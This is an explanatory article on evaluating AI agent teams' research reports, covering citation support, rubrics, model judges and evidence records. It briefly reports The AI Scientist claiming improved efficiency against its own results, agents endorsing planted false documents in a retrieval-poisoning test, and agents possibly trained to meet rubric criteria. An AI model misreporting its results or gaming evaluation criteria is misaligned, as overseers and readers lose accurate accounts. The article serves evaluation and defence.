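# Evaluating the Work of AI Agent Teams on Open-Ended Tasks Without Automated Tests

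## What agent teams produce and what there is to judge

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a file reader, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent team is several agents, each with its own role, that pass work to one another to produce one output. The best-known output is the research report, which answers a user's question in pages of prose with citations. Companies offer this as "deep research", with a single agent in some products and a team in others. Teams also write literature syntheses and investigative articles.

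The argument for using more than one agent is that a team can work on many parts of a task at once. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent searched slowly, step by step, and failed, while a team split up the job and found the answers. According to the same article, a team uses about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. A team therefore makes sense only for important questions, and wrong answers to these do harm.

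### From a question to a cited report

Agent teams vary in design, but the same roles recur. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed three leading open-source systems and found the same three roles in each. Searchers condense the pages returned by a web search, researchers turn that material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final text. Many teams also have a writer that does the drafting.

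Some teams add a verifier, an agent that checks specific claims or steps against evidence and returns a verdict. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for coordinating agents, the verifier receives the proposed answer, the original task and the supporting reports. The orchestrator must keep working until a verifier confirms the answer or there is no way left to find new evidence. The verifier in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) starts earlier. It reviews the plan and can reject it, then checks citations during the research and compares the draft with the findings.

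A critic has a less specific task, which is to look for weaknesses in a draft and argue for changes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) traces reviewer and critic roles to 2023 frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, which turned one language model into a team with set procedures. The survey only partly supports the claim that more debate gives better answers, because some of the reported gains disappear in comparisons with equal budgets.

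An invented example, used again in later sections, shows how work moves through a team. A resident asks whether a town has good terms in its water contracts. The team has five agents: an orchestrator, a searcher, two researchers and a writer. The orchestrator plans the work and gives one researcher the supply contracts and the other the treatment and metering contracts. Its instructions have to be fairly exact. When Anthropic's lead agent sent out instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

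The searcher then runs the queries and condenses the council minutes, tender notices and press reports it finds. The researchers write their notes. The orchestrator reads them and either sends out another round of tasks or asks the writer for a draft, which it assembles into the final text.

How a team handles citations depends on its design. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system in which every snippet of evidence carries an identifier computed from its source's web address. The agent that merges the snippets keeps the identifiers, and the writer agent turns them into a bibliography at the end. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent searches the finished report and the documents for the places where citations belong. An agent that adds citations afterwards can pick a page that fits the sentence but is not the page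 the sentence came from.

When agents hand work to each other, they usually condense and reword it. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a "telephone game", in which both the content and its citations can be corrupted, and error rates differ a good deal between roles. Finding where something went wrong requires the trace, which is the log of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. When users told Anthropic that its agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or a broken tool until they added full tracing.

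The invented team produces a 4,000-word report, backed by five traces. The report contains 200 claims, each a statement that someone can check on its own. For example, "the supply contract runs to 2041" is one claim, and "the supply contract runs to 2041 and the price rises with inflation" is two. Nobody has checked any of the 200 claims yet, because the team has no verifier or critic.

### Why there is no test suite

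Suppose the resident had asked instead for a program that calculates a household's water bill. A programmer could write a test suite that runs the program on twenty households and compares the results with the correct bills. Because each bill has a right answer, a computer can do the comparison in seconds and get the same result whoever runs it. A program that gets even one bill wrong has failed, however elegant its code, but one that passes may still make mistakes in cases the twenty households don't cover.

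Nobody can write such a list for the report on the contracts. Writing that report is an open-ended task, meaning that it has many acceptable outputs and no program can decide whether a given output is correct.

A team's report can be good and still differ greatly from a reference report written by an expert, because two good reports on the same question may hardly overlap. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two reports on Japan's elderly consumers up to 2050. One estimates total demand under three scenarios and tests how sensitive the forecast is to income. The other divides older people by age, income and living arrangement and looks for business opportunities in each group. Both answer the task, but either would score poorly if it were graded on its similarity to the other.

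References also go out of date. One task in *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) asks for a history of artistic styles up to the day of the evaluation, so last year's reference answer is no longer quite right. Closeness to a reference is also a single number, which can't show that a report is good in some respects and bad in others. When Wu and colleagues scored nine systems on a 100-point scale, Kimi Researcher beat LongCat-DeepResearch by 7.91 points on readability but lost to it by 7.05 on evidence and 12.44 on reasoning.

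Some benchmarks keep the reference in a weaker role. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, uses a model judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares outputs. The judge scores both the team's report and a reference report, and the final figure is

100 × S_team / (S_team + S_ref)

so that two equally good reports give 50. By this measure the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives its own system 55.25, which means that the judge rated its reports roughly 1.2 times as high as the references. The judge scores under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Truth is not among them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, raise a further worry about circularity, since language models wrote the reference reports as well.

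Their own alternative is the rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge scores an output. For a task on whether social media has done society more good than harm, their rubric gives 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning a policy response, and subtracts 4 for blanket statements about mental health without citations. Wang and colleagues say that the items on their similar checklists "function as unit tests", which in programming are tests of one small part of a program. The comparison is only partly right. For example, one item checks whether a report provides the size of a certain market for 2024 and 2025. A model has to read the report to decide, and a report with the wrong market size passes because the item tests only whether the report gives a figure.

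### Five questions that a single score merges

That checklist item is an example of a common confusion. "Is this report any good?" combines at least five questions, and answering each one requires different material.

The invented water report contains this sentence: "The 2019 renewal cut the bulk price of water by 12%, so the town now has better terms than its neighbours." The citation leads to a local newspaper article that does give 12%, but the journalist misplaced a decimal point, and the figure in the signed contract is 1.2%.

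| Question | What a checker needs | Answer for the invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Is each claim supported? | The claim and the passage it cites | Yes for the price cut: the newspaper gives 12% |
| Is it true? | The best evidence available, cited or not | No: the contract gives 1.2% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The premises, granted for the moment, and the reasoning | No: the report gives no neighbouring town's price |
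| Is anything important missing? | Knowledge of the subject from outside the report | Yes: another clause lets the company raise the price after five years |
| Is the text of use to its reader? | The reader, or a good description of one | Partly: it is short and clear, but the resident cannot rely on it |

A claim is supported if its cited source states or entails it. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which formally defined when a model's statement is "attributable to identified sources". A rough test is to put "according to this source" in front of the claim and ask whether a careful reader of the source would agree. The 12% figure passes this test because it matches the cited article, but the article itself is wrong, and comparing the two can't reveal that error.

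People who build evaluations routinely confuse support with truth, often through the names they choose. The rubric in Anthropic's article has an item called "factual accuracy", which it defines as whether claims match sources. Hirsch and colleagues call the share of supported claims the field's standard "factuality metric", though it also measures support rather than truth.

The difference between a supported claim and a true one matters because sources can be wrong and agents may not notice. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated credible-looking documents that supported it. They then added one such document to the material the agents could retrieve and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own. No reports did so without the document,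 but 54.7% did with it, averaged over the systems tested. Five models with search access had already classed every one of these documents as misleading when checking it was their only task, so a model could detect the falsehood if it looked for it. These documents were made to deceive, and ordinary web pages will each do less damage. But a sentence that accurately cites such a document still passes a check of whether its source supports it.

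A citation can also fail to support a claim when its source is real. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes a Chinese legal research report that cites a real appellate judgment for the claim that the court treated a family property arrangement as a gift contract. "Gift contract dispute" was only the label for the type of case, and the report reversed the court's reasoning. Such failures are not rare. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, a model judge assessed 4,649 citations to real papers and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partially supported it, and 15.9% did not support it at all.

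Checking each citation doesn't answer the last three questions in the table. Sharma and colleagues found that the best systems they tested met under 68% of the rubric on average, mainly because they missed context that the question implied and reasoned badly about what they had retrieved. A report can have both faults even if every citation is correct.

### Putting numbers on support and agreement

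Two measures of citation support are common. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation whose cited sources support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. For example, a paragraph might have four claims that need a citation. Claim A has three citations, of which one supports it. Claims B and C have one good citation each, and claim D has none. Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A team can raise recall by adding more sources to every sentence, but precision falls if many of them don't support the claim, and the reader has more sources to open. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters measured recall at 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI, two search engines of the time.

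Both measures depend on a rater's judgment of what counts as support, and raters differ. The usual check is to have two raters judge the same items and see how often they agree, but raw agreement makes them look more reliable than they are. If 87 of 100 claims are supported, a rater who marks every claim "supported" without reading it will agree with a perfectly accurate rater on 87 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level:

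κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 claims. They both mark 80 as supported and 6 as unsupported, and they disagree on the other 14, with each person marking seven of those as supported. Observed agreement is 0.86. Each person used "supported" for 87 claims and "unsupported" for 13, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree at a rate of 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.774. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38, compared with exactly 0 for the rater who never reads.

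A real study had nearly the same raw agreement but a much higher kappa. Wu and colleagues asked people to choose the better report in each of 80 pairs, and their automatic method made the same choice in 69 of them (86.25%), for a kappa of 0.746. Kappa is higher here because the choices were more evenly spread, so chance would have produced only about 46% agreement, as calculated from the two published figures.

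An automatic method's score is easier to interpret when we know how well people agree with one another. Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators sort each of 50 sentences into six categories of citation error or correctness, and kappa between them was 0.71. Their automatic method reached 0.62 against the final human labels. That looks respectable next to 0.71, because some of the method's apparent errors are in cases where careful people also disagree.

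## Writing the criteria and scoring a report against them

The resident's question about the water contracts is easy to understand, but answers to it are hard to grade because it leaves open which contracts count, what to compare the terms with and how much the resident already knows. The agents will settle these points as they work, and a judge who sees only the finished report may not notice that they could have settled them differently. Whoever commissions the report should therefore write the criteria before the agents start.

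### Turning a brief into yes/no questions

A model can help find the gaps in a brief by listing the points that need clarifying. For LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues had two deep-research models produce such lists for draft questions. Experts reviewed the lists and rewrote each question with a clear scope and, where it mattered, an audience and a format. For the water question, such a list would probably include whether to cover treatment and metering as well as supply, and whether "good" means better than the neighbouring towns.

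The answers become requirements. Some are explicit, meaning the brief asks for them outright, and others are implicit, meaning a well-informed reader would expect them anyway. For example, Sharma and colleagues say a good explanation of a medical treatment also mentions side effects or costs, even if the request doesn't. In their benchmark, ResearchRubrics, 39.4% of the criteria are implicit and 27.7% are explicit, and the rest cover such things as synthesis, citations and clarity. Implicit criteria accounted for 45% to 49% of the failures in an average task, somewhat more than their share of the list.

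Each requirement should be worded so that a judge can mark it yes or no. A judge can do this for "the report gives the current bulk price per cubic metre" but not for "the report covers prices well." If an item requires a name, a date and a working link, LiveResearchBench instructs its judge to give no credit to a report with only two of them. It also gives no credit for describing how someone could find a figure or for noting that the figure was unavailable. Under that last rule, if the metering contract isn't public, a report that says so scores the same on that item as one that ignores metering, so it's worth adding a separate criterion to reward the honest report.

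Small changes in a criterion's wording affect how well a model judge matches human experts. Sharma and colleagues measured this with macro F1, an agreement score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Adding a few short examples to a criterion raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 0.20 on yes/no verdicts, probably because the rewriting shifted their meaning and emphasis.

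Vague terms also seem to reduce agreement between judges. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from LiveResearchBench's) draws its criteria from Chinese financial research. Two model judges graded the same 989 reports in two ways. Kappa between them was 0.71 on yes/no checks with stated conditions for passing, but the median kappa was 0.16 on ten general rules about faulty arguments, which left each judge to decide what counts as "overstated". The wording may explain only part of the gap, because a bad argument is harder to spot than a missing figure and one judge ran at a lower effort setting on the general rules.

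### Weights and the score

Some criteria matter more than others, and some describe faults. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory criterion, without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, and weights of 1 to 3 mark optional ones. A negative criterion describes a fault, so "yes" means that the report has the fault and loses points. A short rubric for the invented water report might look like this:

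| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear answer on whether the terms are good | +5 | Yes |
| Gives the end dates of the supply, treatment and metering contracts | +5 | Yes |
| Compares the bulk price with the price in at least two neighbouring towns | +3 | No |
| Explains the legal terms it uses | +2 | Yes |
| Gives at least one price or price change that differs from the signed contract | −4 | Yes |

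The score is the sum of the earned weights, including any penalties, over the sum of the positive weights:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (wᵢ where wᵢ > 0)

Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, and mᵢ is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The invented report earns 5 + 5 + 2 and loses 4 for stating a 1.2% price cut as 12%. That gives 8/15, or 53%. Without the error it would score 12/15, or 80%. The denominator includes only the positive weights. A report can score below zero if its penalties exceed the points it earns. For example, one that explained its legal terms but met no other positive criterion and got a price wrong would score −2/15, or −13%.

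People can reasonably disagree about the weights, because they depend on a judgment of what the reader needs. For example, three points for the comparison with other towns looks low, because "good terms" means little without a comparison. If it were worth 5 points, the score would drop to 8/17, or 47%.

Some rubrics also allow half marks, with mᵢ set to 0.5 for a criterion that a report partly meets. Dropping half marks can raise a report's score, as an example from Sharma and colleagues shows. A report on social media meets a 5-point criterion, misses a 3-point one and partly commits a 4-point fault. With half marks it gets (5 − 2)/8, or 37.5%. With yes/no verdicts, the partial fault counts as absent and the score rises to 62.5%. A negative criterion should therefore specify how much of the fault is enough to count, which is why the last line of the table has "at least one". Even so, model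 judges agreed with experts much more closely on yes/no verdicts, with a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 with half marks. Some of that difference is expected, because a third verdict gives raters another way to disagree.

### Who writes the criteria

Expert criteria take a long time to write. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt. One expert drafted a prompt with its criteria, a second returned it for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. "Expert" here means someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is good at designing tasks. The experts chose fields they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

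Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, the highest of the three products that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025. Systems have improved since. In September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reported scores of 79.83% for Meituan's own system and 64.92% to 74.21% for three commercial products. Meituan ran this comparison itself, but used the benchmark's original criteria.

Models write criteria much faster than people do. For LiveResearchBench, GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each question, and successive groups of experts then marked items as appropriate, unnecessary or in need of change. Sharma and colleagues object that reviewers who start from a model's list may stay anchored to it. Editing a list also does little to reveal missing criteria. If a similar model then grades the reports, it may miss the same things.

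In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much model-written criteria help. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had three experts choose the better report in each pair. They then measured how often different methods gave the higher score to the report most of the experts preferred, using held-out pairs.

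| Method | Picks the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric, written by people for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report without a question-specific rubric | 60.3% |
| A rubric written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% |
| A rubric for each question, written by a smaller model trained on expert preferences | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. Writing a rubric for each question improved GPT-5's result by only half a percentage point over scoring the reports without one. The pairs were hard to judge because the team had removed reports with obvious factual errors and kept the two best for each question. Even the experts agreed with one another on only 71.4% of comparisons. A general rubric may still be good enough to catch a bad report. But these results give little reason to think that a model judges better with a model-written rubric than without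 one, unless human judgments have shaped the rubric.

Another approach is to extract criteria from what experts have already written. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA as taking criteria from survey papers for 21,400 questions, with about 7.5 criteria per question. DeepResearch Bench II takes its 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks from investigative articles by experts. Its builders extracted the criteria automatically and revised them manually, and experts spent more than 400 hours on review. That is about two and a half minutes of review per criterion, while ResearchRubrics took over an hour of work per criterion.

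Criteria extracted from one article reflect one author's choices, and RubricAtlas measures how much this matters. Wang and colleagues sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, such as studies of the operations and value of oil and gas producers. A language model extracted the questions that each report answers, matched those that recur across reports, and discarded most questions found in fewer than three reports. The remaining questions then received detailed yes/no checks. For oil and gas producers, one question is which verifiable strengths a firm has over comparable firms, and whether those strengths can last. Its checks include whether the report names the other firms and gives comparable figures for them.

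A typical report covers only 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together cover 79% on average, and ten cover 96%. When the team rescored ten agents using only the questions found in the one report behind each task, scores rose by 10.5 points on average and the ranking changed. Kendall's tau between the new ranking and the one based on all the questions was 0.60 (1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones). Using the same number of randomly chosen questions gave a tau of 0.81. Part of the shift occurs because single reports contain a larger share of common questions, on which the agents do better.

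RubricAtlas still relies on models to do the matching. The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 297 of the matches between source questions and their general versions and judged 77.8% faithful. A recurring question also isn't necessarily important. Someone preparing the water rubric could still do a small version of this by hand, reading several audits of other towns' water contracts and listing the questions that keep coming up. The list would probably include whether the contract allows later price increases. The five-line rubric above has no line for this, so the invented report loses no points for leaving it out.

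### One score, many checks or a comparison

Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system describes an early and fairly simple practice, in which the engineers started with about 20 queries that resembled real use. This was enough because early changes had large effects. A new prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, or from 6 successes to 16. The engineers could not have detected an improvement of three percentage points, since each query counted for five.

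A model judge scored every output on five criteria: whether the claims matched the sources, whether the cited sources matched the claims, whether the report covered everything requested, whether it used primary sources, and whether the agents used their tools sensibly. The engineers tried several judges for the different parts but settled on a single call that returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail. They found this the most consistent and the closest to human judgment, though they published no figure for how often the two agreed. The judge worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which three drug companies have the largest research budgets. People still caught problems the judge missed, including the early agents' habit of choosing content farms over academic papers.

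Later evaluations use many more criteria and tailor them to each task, with about 26 per task in ResearchRubrics and 71 in DeepResearch Bench II. The criteria also cover reasoning, which none of Anthropic's five did.

Overall ratings have worked less well elsewhere. In a conference presentation, Wang and colleagues reported that a model judge that gave each LiveResearchBench report a plain score from 1 to 5 agreed with people less than half the time. Their paper puts agreement below 60% for single ratings on a fixed scale, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The judges' explanations suggest that a judge would decide a report was "overall well written" and then rarely examine it in detail, so it missed errors and gave inflated scores. These results don't flatly contradict Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic's single call still covered five named criteria.

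LiveResearchBench's replacement, called DeepEval, splits quality into six parts and gives the judge something specific to find or compare in each.

| Part | What the judge does | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answers ten yes/no questions, the same for every report | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answers yes/no questions written for the task | 100% |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions, and the count sets the score | 82.0% |
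| Citation association | Lists factual claims without a proper citation, and the count sets the score | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Compares the report with a baseline report | 92.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Opens the links and checks whether they support the claims | 87.1% |

The way these percentages were measured makes them higher than ordinary agreement rates. For presentation and coverage, a human expert first answered the questions alone, then read the verdicts and reasons of three model judges and picked the judge or judges they preferred. This counted as agreement if the pick included at least one of the two models that DeepEval uses. For consistency, people reviewed 128 contradictions that the judges had flagged, which doesn't show how many the judges missed. The table therefore doesn't establish that agreement rose from below 50% to nearly 100%. The more certain gain is that the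 judge now lists specific faults that a person can look up.

A report with nine uncited claims gets a citation-association score of 50, regardless of its length. Nine would be less than 5% of the 200 claims in the invented report, but nearly half the claims in a report with 20. Anyone comparing reports of different lengths should divide the count by the number of claims.

DeepEval switches to pairwise comparison for depth, because an absolute score for depth is hard to interpret. The judge rates both reports from 0 to 5 on five aspects, such as how finely they break down causes and whether they question assumptions. It then rates them again in reverse order, in case it favours whichever comes first. A report wins if its total is more than one point higher. Pairwise comparison is good for choosing between two versions of an agent team, but the winning report may still be bad. It also isn't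 always more accurate. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the experts' choice in 59.9% of pairs when it compared the reports directly, and in 60.3% when it scored them separately.

RACE, a DeepResearch Bench metric, scores a report relative to a reference report. For each task, a model generates the criteria and their weights under the benchmark's four headings. A report as good as the reference gets 50. The formula compresses differences at the top, so a report that the judge rates one and a half times as high as the reference gets 60, and one rated twice as high gets 67.

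RACE also shows circularity most clearly. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and reports from Gemini Deep Research as the references, and Gemini Deep Research came first among the research agents, with 48.88 against 46.98 for OpenAI's product. Meituan's comparison of September 2026 used the same references but GPT-5.5 as the judge, and Gemini's product came last of four with 50.21, while ChatGPT's scored 54.95. The products had changed in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that either judge favoured its own company's product, but a RACE score is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it. A later benchmark, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), refined the prompts and added structured checklists to make the scoring more precise and reproducible.

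### How a good score can mislead

A report can often meet a criterion with one sentence. Two prices from neighbouring towns would earn the invented report its missing 3 points, even if the comparison is worthless because one of the towns owns its reservoir. In LiveResearchBench, Grok-4 Heavy's work was broad but shallow. It had the highest coverage score of the 17 systems, 89.3, but barely beat the baseline on depth.

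Length makes this harder to judge. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports scored somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.28 for two of the three products, possibly because they contained more of what the reader needs. RubricAtlas tested this by editing 30 reports. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one of the judges. Adding 40% irrelevant text or repeating paragraphs produced no detectable gain, though the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about three points. RubricAtlas didn't test on-topic filler, which is what a writer aiming at the checklist would produce.

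RubricAtlas's completeness score, like the checklist item on market size, doesn't measure correctness. A report gets the same credit for a wrong peer comparison as for a right one, so Wang and colleagues assess the validity of arguments separately.

Criteria can leak to the writing agents. If the orchestrator's instructions include "compare the bulk price with at least two neighbouring towns", the report will probably name two towns. A pass on that criterion then shows that the agents can follow instructions, but is no longer evidence that they understood what the resident wanted to know. The resident does want the comparison, however, so keeping every requirement secret would be perverse. A reasonable compromise is to put everything the reader needs into the brief and hold back the weights, the exact wording and a few implicit criteria as a test.

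Benchmarks withhold more from their agents, but those agents have access to the open web. Meituan gave the answering agents only the task prompt. Sharma and colleagues have published all their criteria, so an agent could in principle find them. In DeepResearch Bench II, an agent could find the expert article behind each task, so a criterion scores −1 if the supporting sentence cites that article. In RubricAtlas, the title of the report behind the task turned up in 53 of 980 runs, but those runs scored no higher than the others.

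Leakage through training is less visible. Lv and colleagues used their rubrics as rewards when training an agent, and its RACE score rose from 41.8 to 49.3. The rubrics weren't the benchmark's own, so the agent may have become better at research. But if a company trains its agents on one set of model-graded criteria and tests them on a very similar set, it can't easily tell whether they got better at research or only at meeting the criteria. A useful check is to have the reports read by experts who haven't seen either set.

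The most serious problem with a total score is that it can be high despite a fatal error. In ResearchRubrics, errors severe enough to make the answer harmful or invalidate its reasoning get a weight of −4 or −5, and the formula only subtracts that many points. With five criteria the deduction is noticeable, as the drop from 80% to 53% showed. But if the water rubric had 25 positive criteria with an average weight of 3, a report that met them all and lost 4 points for getting the price cut wrong would still score 71/75, or 95%. Middling totals are ambiguous too, as Sharma and colleagues point out, because 60% can mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or only a lack of polish.

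RubricAtlas limits the problem with a stricter penalty. If a report substitutes something easier for what the question needs, such as an industry average in place of named competitors, that whole part of the analysis scores zero. The report still keeps its points for the other parts, so it can get a high total despite a fatal error. It is safer to decide in advance which faults fail a report outright, and to list any unmet mandatory criteria beside the score. For the water report, a price that contradicts the signed contract would be one of those faults. Both the invented report and the version with 95% would then fail.

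## Recording the evidence and checking what code can check

Reviewers can apply a rule such as "a price that contradicts the signed contract fails the report" only if they can find out where each price came from. For the hypothetical water report, that information is scattered among the searches and notes in five traces. An evidence record collects it in one table, kept during the work, that links each claim to the passage, source and agent it came from. If this cuts the time to find a passage from five minutes to one, a reviewer can look up all 200 claims in a little over three hours instead of nearly seventeen.

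### Who writes the record, and when

The agent that reads a page should write the row as it reads. In the invented team, the searcher would save each page it opens and copy out the relevant passages word for word, and a researcher would add the claim it draws from each one. The writer would add a row whenever it reaches a conclusion that no researcher recorded. Ordinary code can fill in the address, the time and the agent's name, since the tools already have them.

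The alternative is to add citations to finished text, as Anthropic's citation agent does, but the cited page may then not be the one the sentence came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call this post-rationalization. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it, and about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded correct answers didn't help. A later check can easily miss the problem, because the cited passage may well support the sentence.

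The trace also dates from the time of the work, but it mainly shows what an agent did, not what its claims rest on. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give an example from The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. Asked to reduce the resources needed for training without losing accuracy, it reported improved efficiency, although its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. The logs showed which code had run, but independent evaluators needed hours to work out how the agent had got from those results to that claim. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that checks after the fact can't recover missing reasoning. Theirs is a position paper without an experiment, and a row in a record is still only the agent's own account. But the row commits the agent to a particular passage before it knows what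 the finished text will need.

The agents shouldn't be able to edit old rows. An agent that keeps its own list of claims can rewrite the list to fit its story, or lose failed claims when it condenses a long conversation (Xia and Wang, 2026). Their system for managing AI-assisted research, *ResearchLoop*, therefore keeps the claims in version-controlled files outside the agent. Agents can add evidence but not delete it, and a claim that fails stays on the list with the reason. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes similar records with two useful additions. Every file has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and a single command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling a model.

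Xia and Wang tested whether their system changes the reports that agents write. Agents did 16 analysis tasks three times each, and a script counted the claims that had no trail of evidence. Compared with an ordinary prompt, the full system cut the share of such claims by 8.4 percentage points, or 63%, which implies a fall from about 13% to 5%. The difference was borderline in a task-by-task comparison (p = 0.08), and the full system's reports also made fewer claims. More importantly, the script checked only that a trail existed, not that the evidence supported the claim. The trial is therefore some evidence that the system improves documentation, but not that it makes reports more accurate.

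### What a row contains

Rasheed and colleagues propose storing an address, an excerpt and a time for each source, and the type of inference and the model for each reasoning step. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) adds a record of how the agent used the evidence, such as which value it extracted and what it compared that value with. A verdict in that design can be "supported", "unsupported", "contradicted" or "needs human review".

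The table below shows three entries from an invented record for the water report, one per column. A real record would have full web addresses.

| Field | Quotation | Computed total | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Councillors called the 2019 renewal "a fair settlement for the town" | The three contracts cost the town €4.3 million in 2025 | The town now has better terms than its neighbours |
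| Exact passage | "The renewal is a fair settlement for the town." | Supply €2.6 million, treatment €1.1 million, metering €0.4 million | "The renewal cut the bulk price by 12%." |
| Source address | Council website, minutes of 14 May 2019 | Council website, accounts for 2025 | Local newspaper's website, article on the renewal |
| Date and saved copy | 7 September 2026, copy 12 | 7 September 2026, copy 31 | 8 September 2026, copy 19 |
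| Agent | Researcher 1 | Writer | Writer |
| Type of support | Direct quotation | Sum of three figures | Inference from the price cut |
| Verdict | Quotation matches | Wrong: the sum is €4.1 million | Needs human review |
| Unresolved doubts | None | Does the treatment figure include tax? | No price for any neighbouring town; nobody has compared the 12% with the signed contract |

The doubts matter most for the inference, because a reader can't tell from the finished sentence that the team never looked up a neighbouring town's price. The record should also include conflicting evidence. If a researcher later opens the signed contract and finds 1.2%, it should add that passage and mark the old claim as contradicted, without overwriting the 12%. Anyone can then see which other claims relied on the wrong figure.

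Rasheed and colleagues also propose measuring such a record by its coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. If 170 of the 200 hypothetical claims had one, coverage would be 85%, and the other 30 would be a good place for a reviewer to start.

### What ordinary code can check

Even without a test suite for the whole water report, a program can compare parts of it with the record.

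| Check | What the code does | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The address is in the retrieval log | Looks for it among the pages the team's tools opened | That the agent read the page or used it |
| The page exists | Requests the page and, if that fails, looks for an archived copy | That the page has anything to do with the claim |
| The quotation is verbatim | Searches for the quoted words in the saved copy | That the words mean the same in their original context |
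| Sums and percentages are right | Recomputes them from the recorded figures | That the figures are right or belong together |
| Names and dates agree | Compares every mention across the sections | That the version they agree on is true |

The 12% price cut passes all the checks that apply to it. The researcher opened the article, the article exists, and the figure is the same throughout the report. But only a reader or a model can judge whether a passage supports a claim, which is the subject of the next section.

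Even a search for quoted words needs rules, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark of legal citations, sets out some workable ones. Only words inside quotation marks count as a quotation. An ellipsis permits a gap but no other change, so the code must find the words on both sides of it. If the writer has changed a letter in brackets, as in "[W]here", the search skips that word.

Code that compares dates also has to track which contract each date belongs to. If the summary gives 2041 as the end of the supply contract and a later section gives 2014, one of them is wrong. But a different end year for the treatment contract may be correct.

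### Addresses that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often cited web addresses fail. They used reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. They also gave three models with web search expert-written questions from 32 fields, which produced 168,021 addresses. Code requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified a failed address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

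Among the ten systems, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. A report with 120 addresses would therefore contain about 4 to 16 with no archived copy, which probably never existed. The two deep-research agents together had a higher rate of these addresses than the eight models with simple search (10.7% against 4.8%), but this was because of Gemini's agent, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. The systems all date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

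Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but they may not be, because a real page that the archive missed and that has since disappeared would also count as hallucinated.

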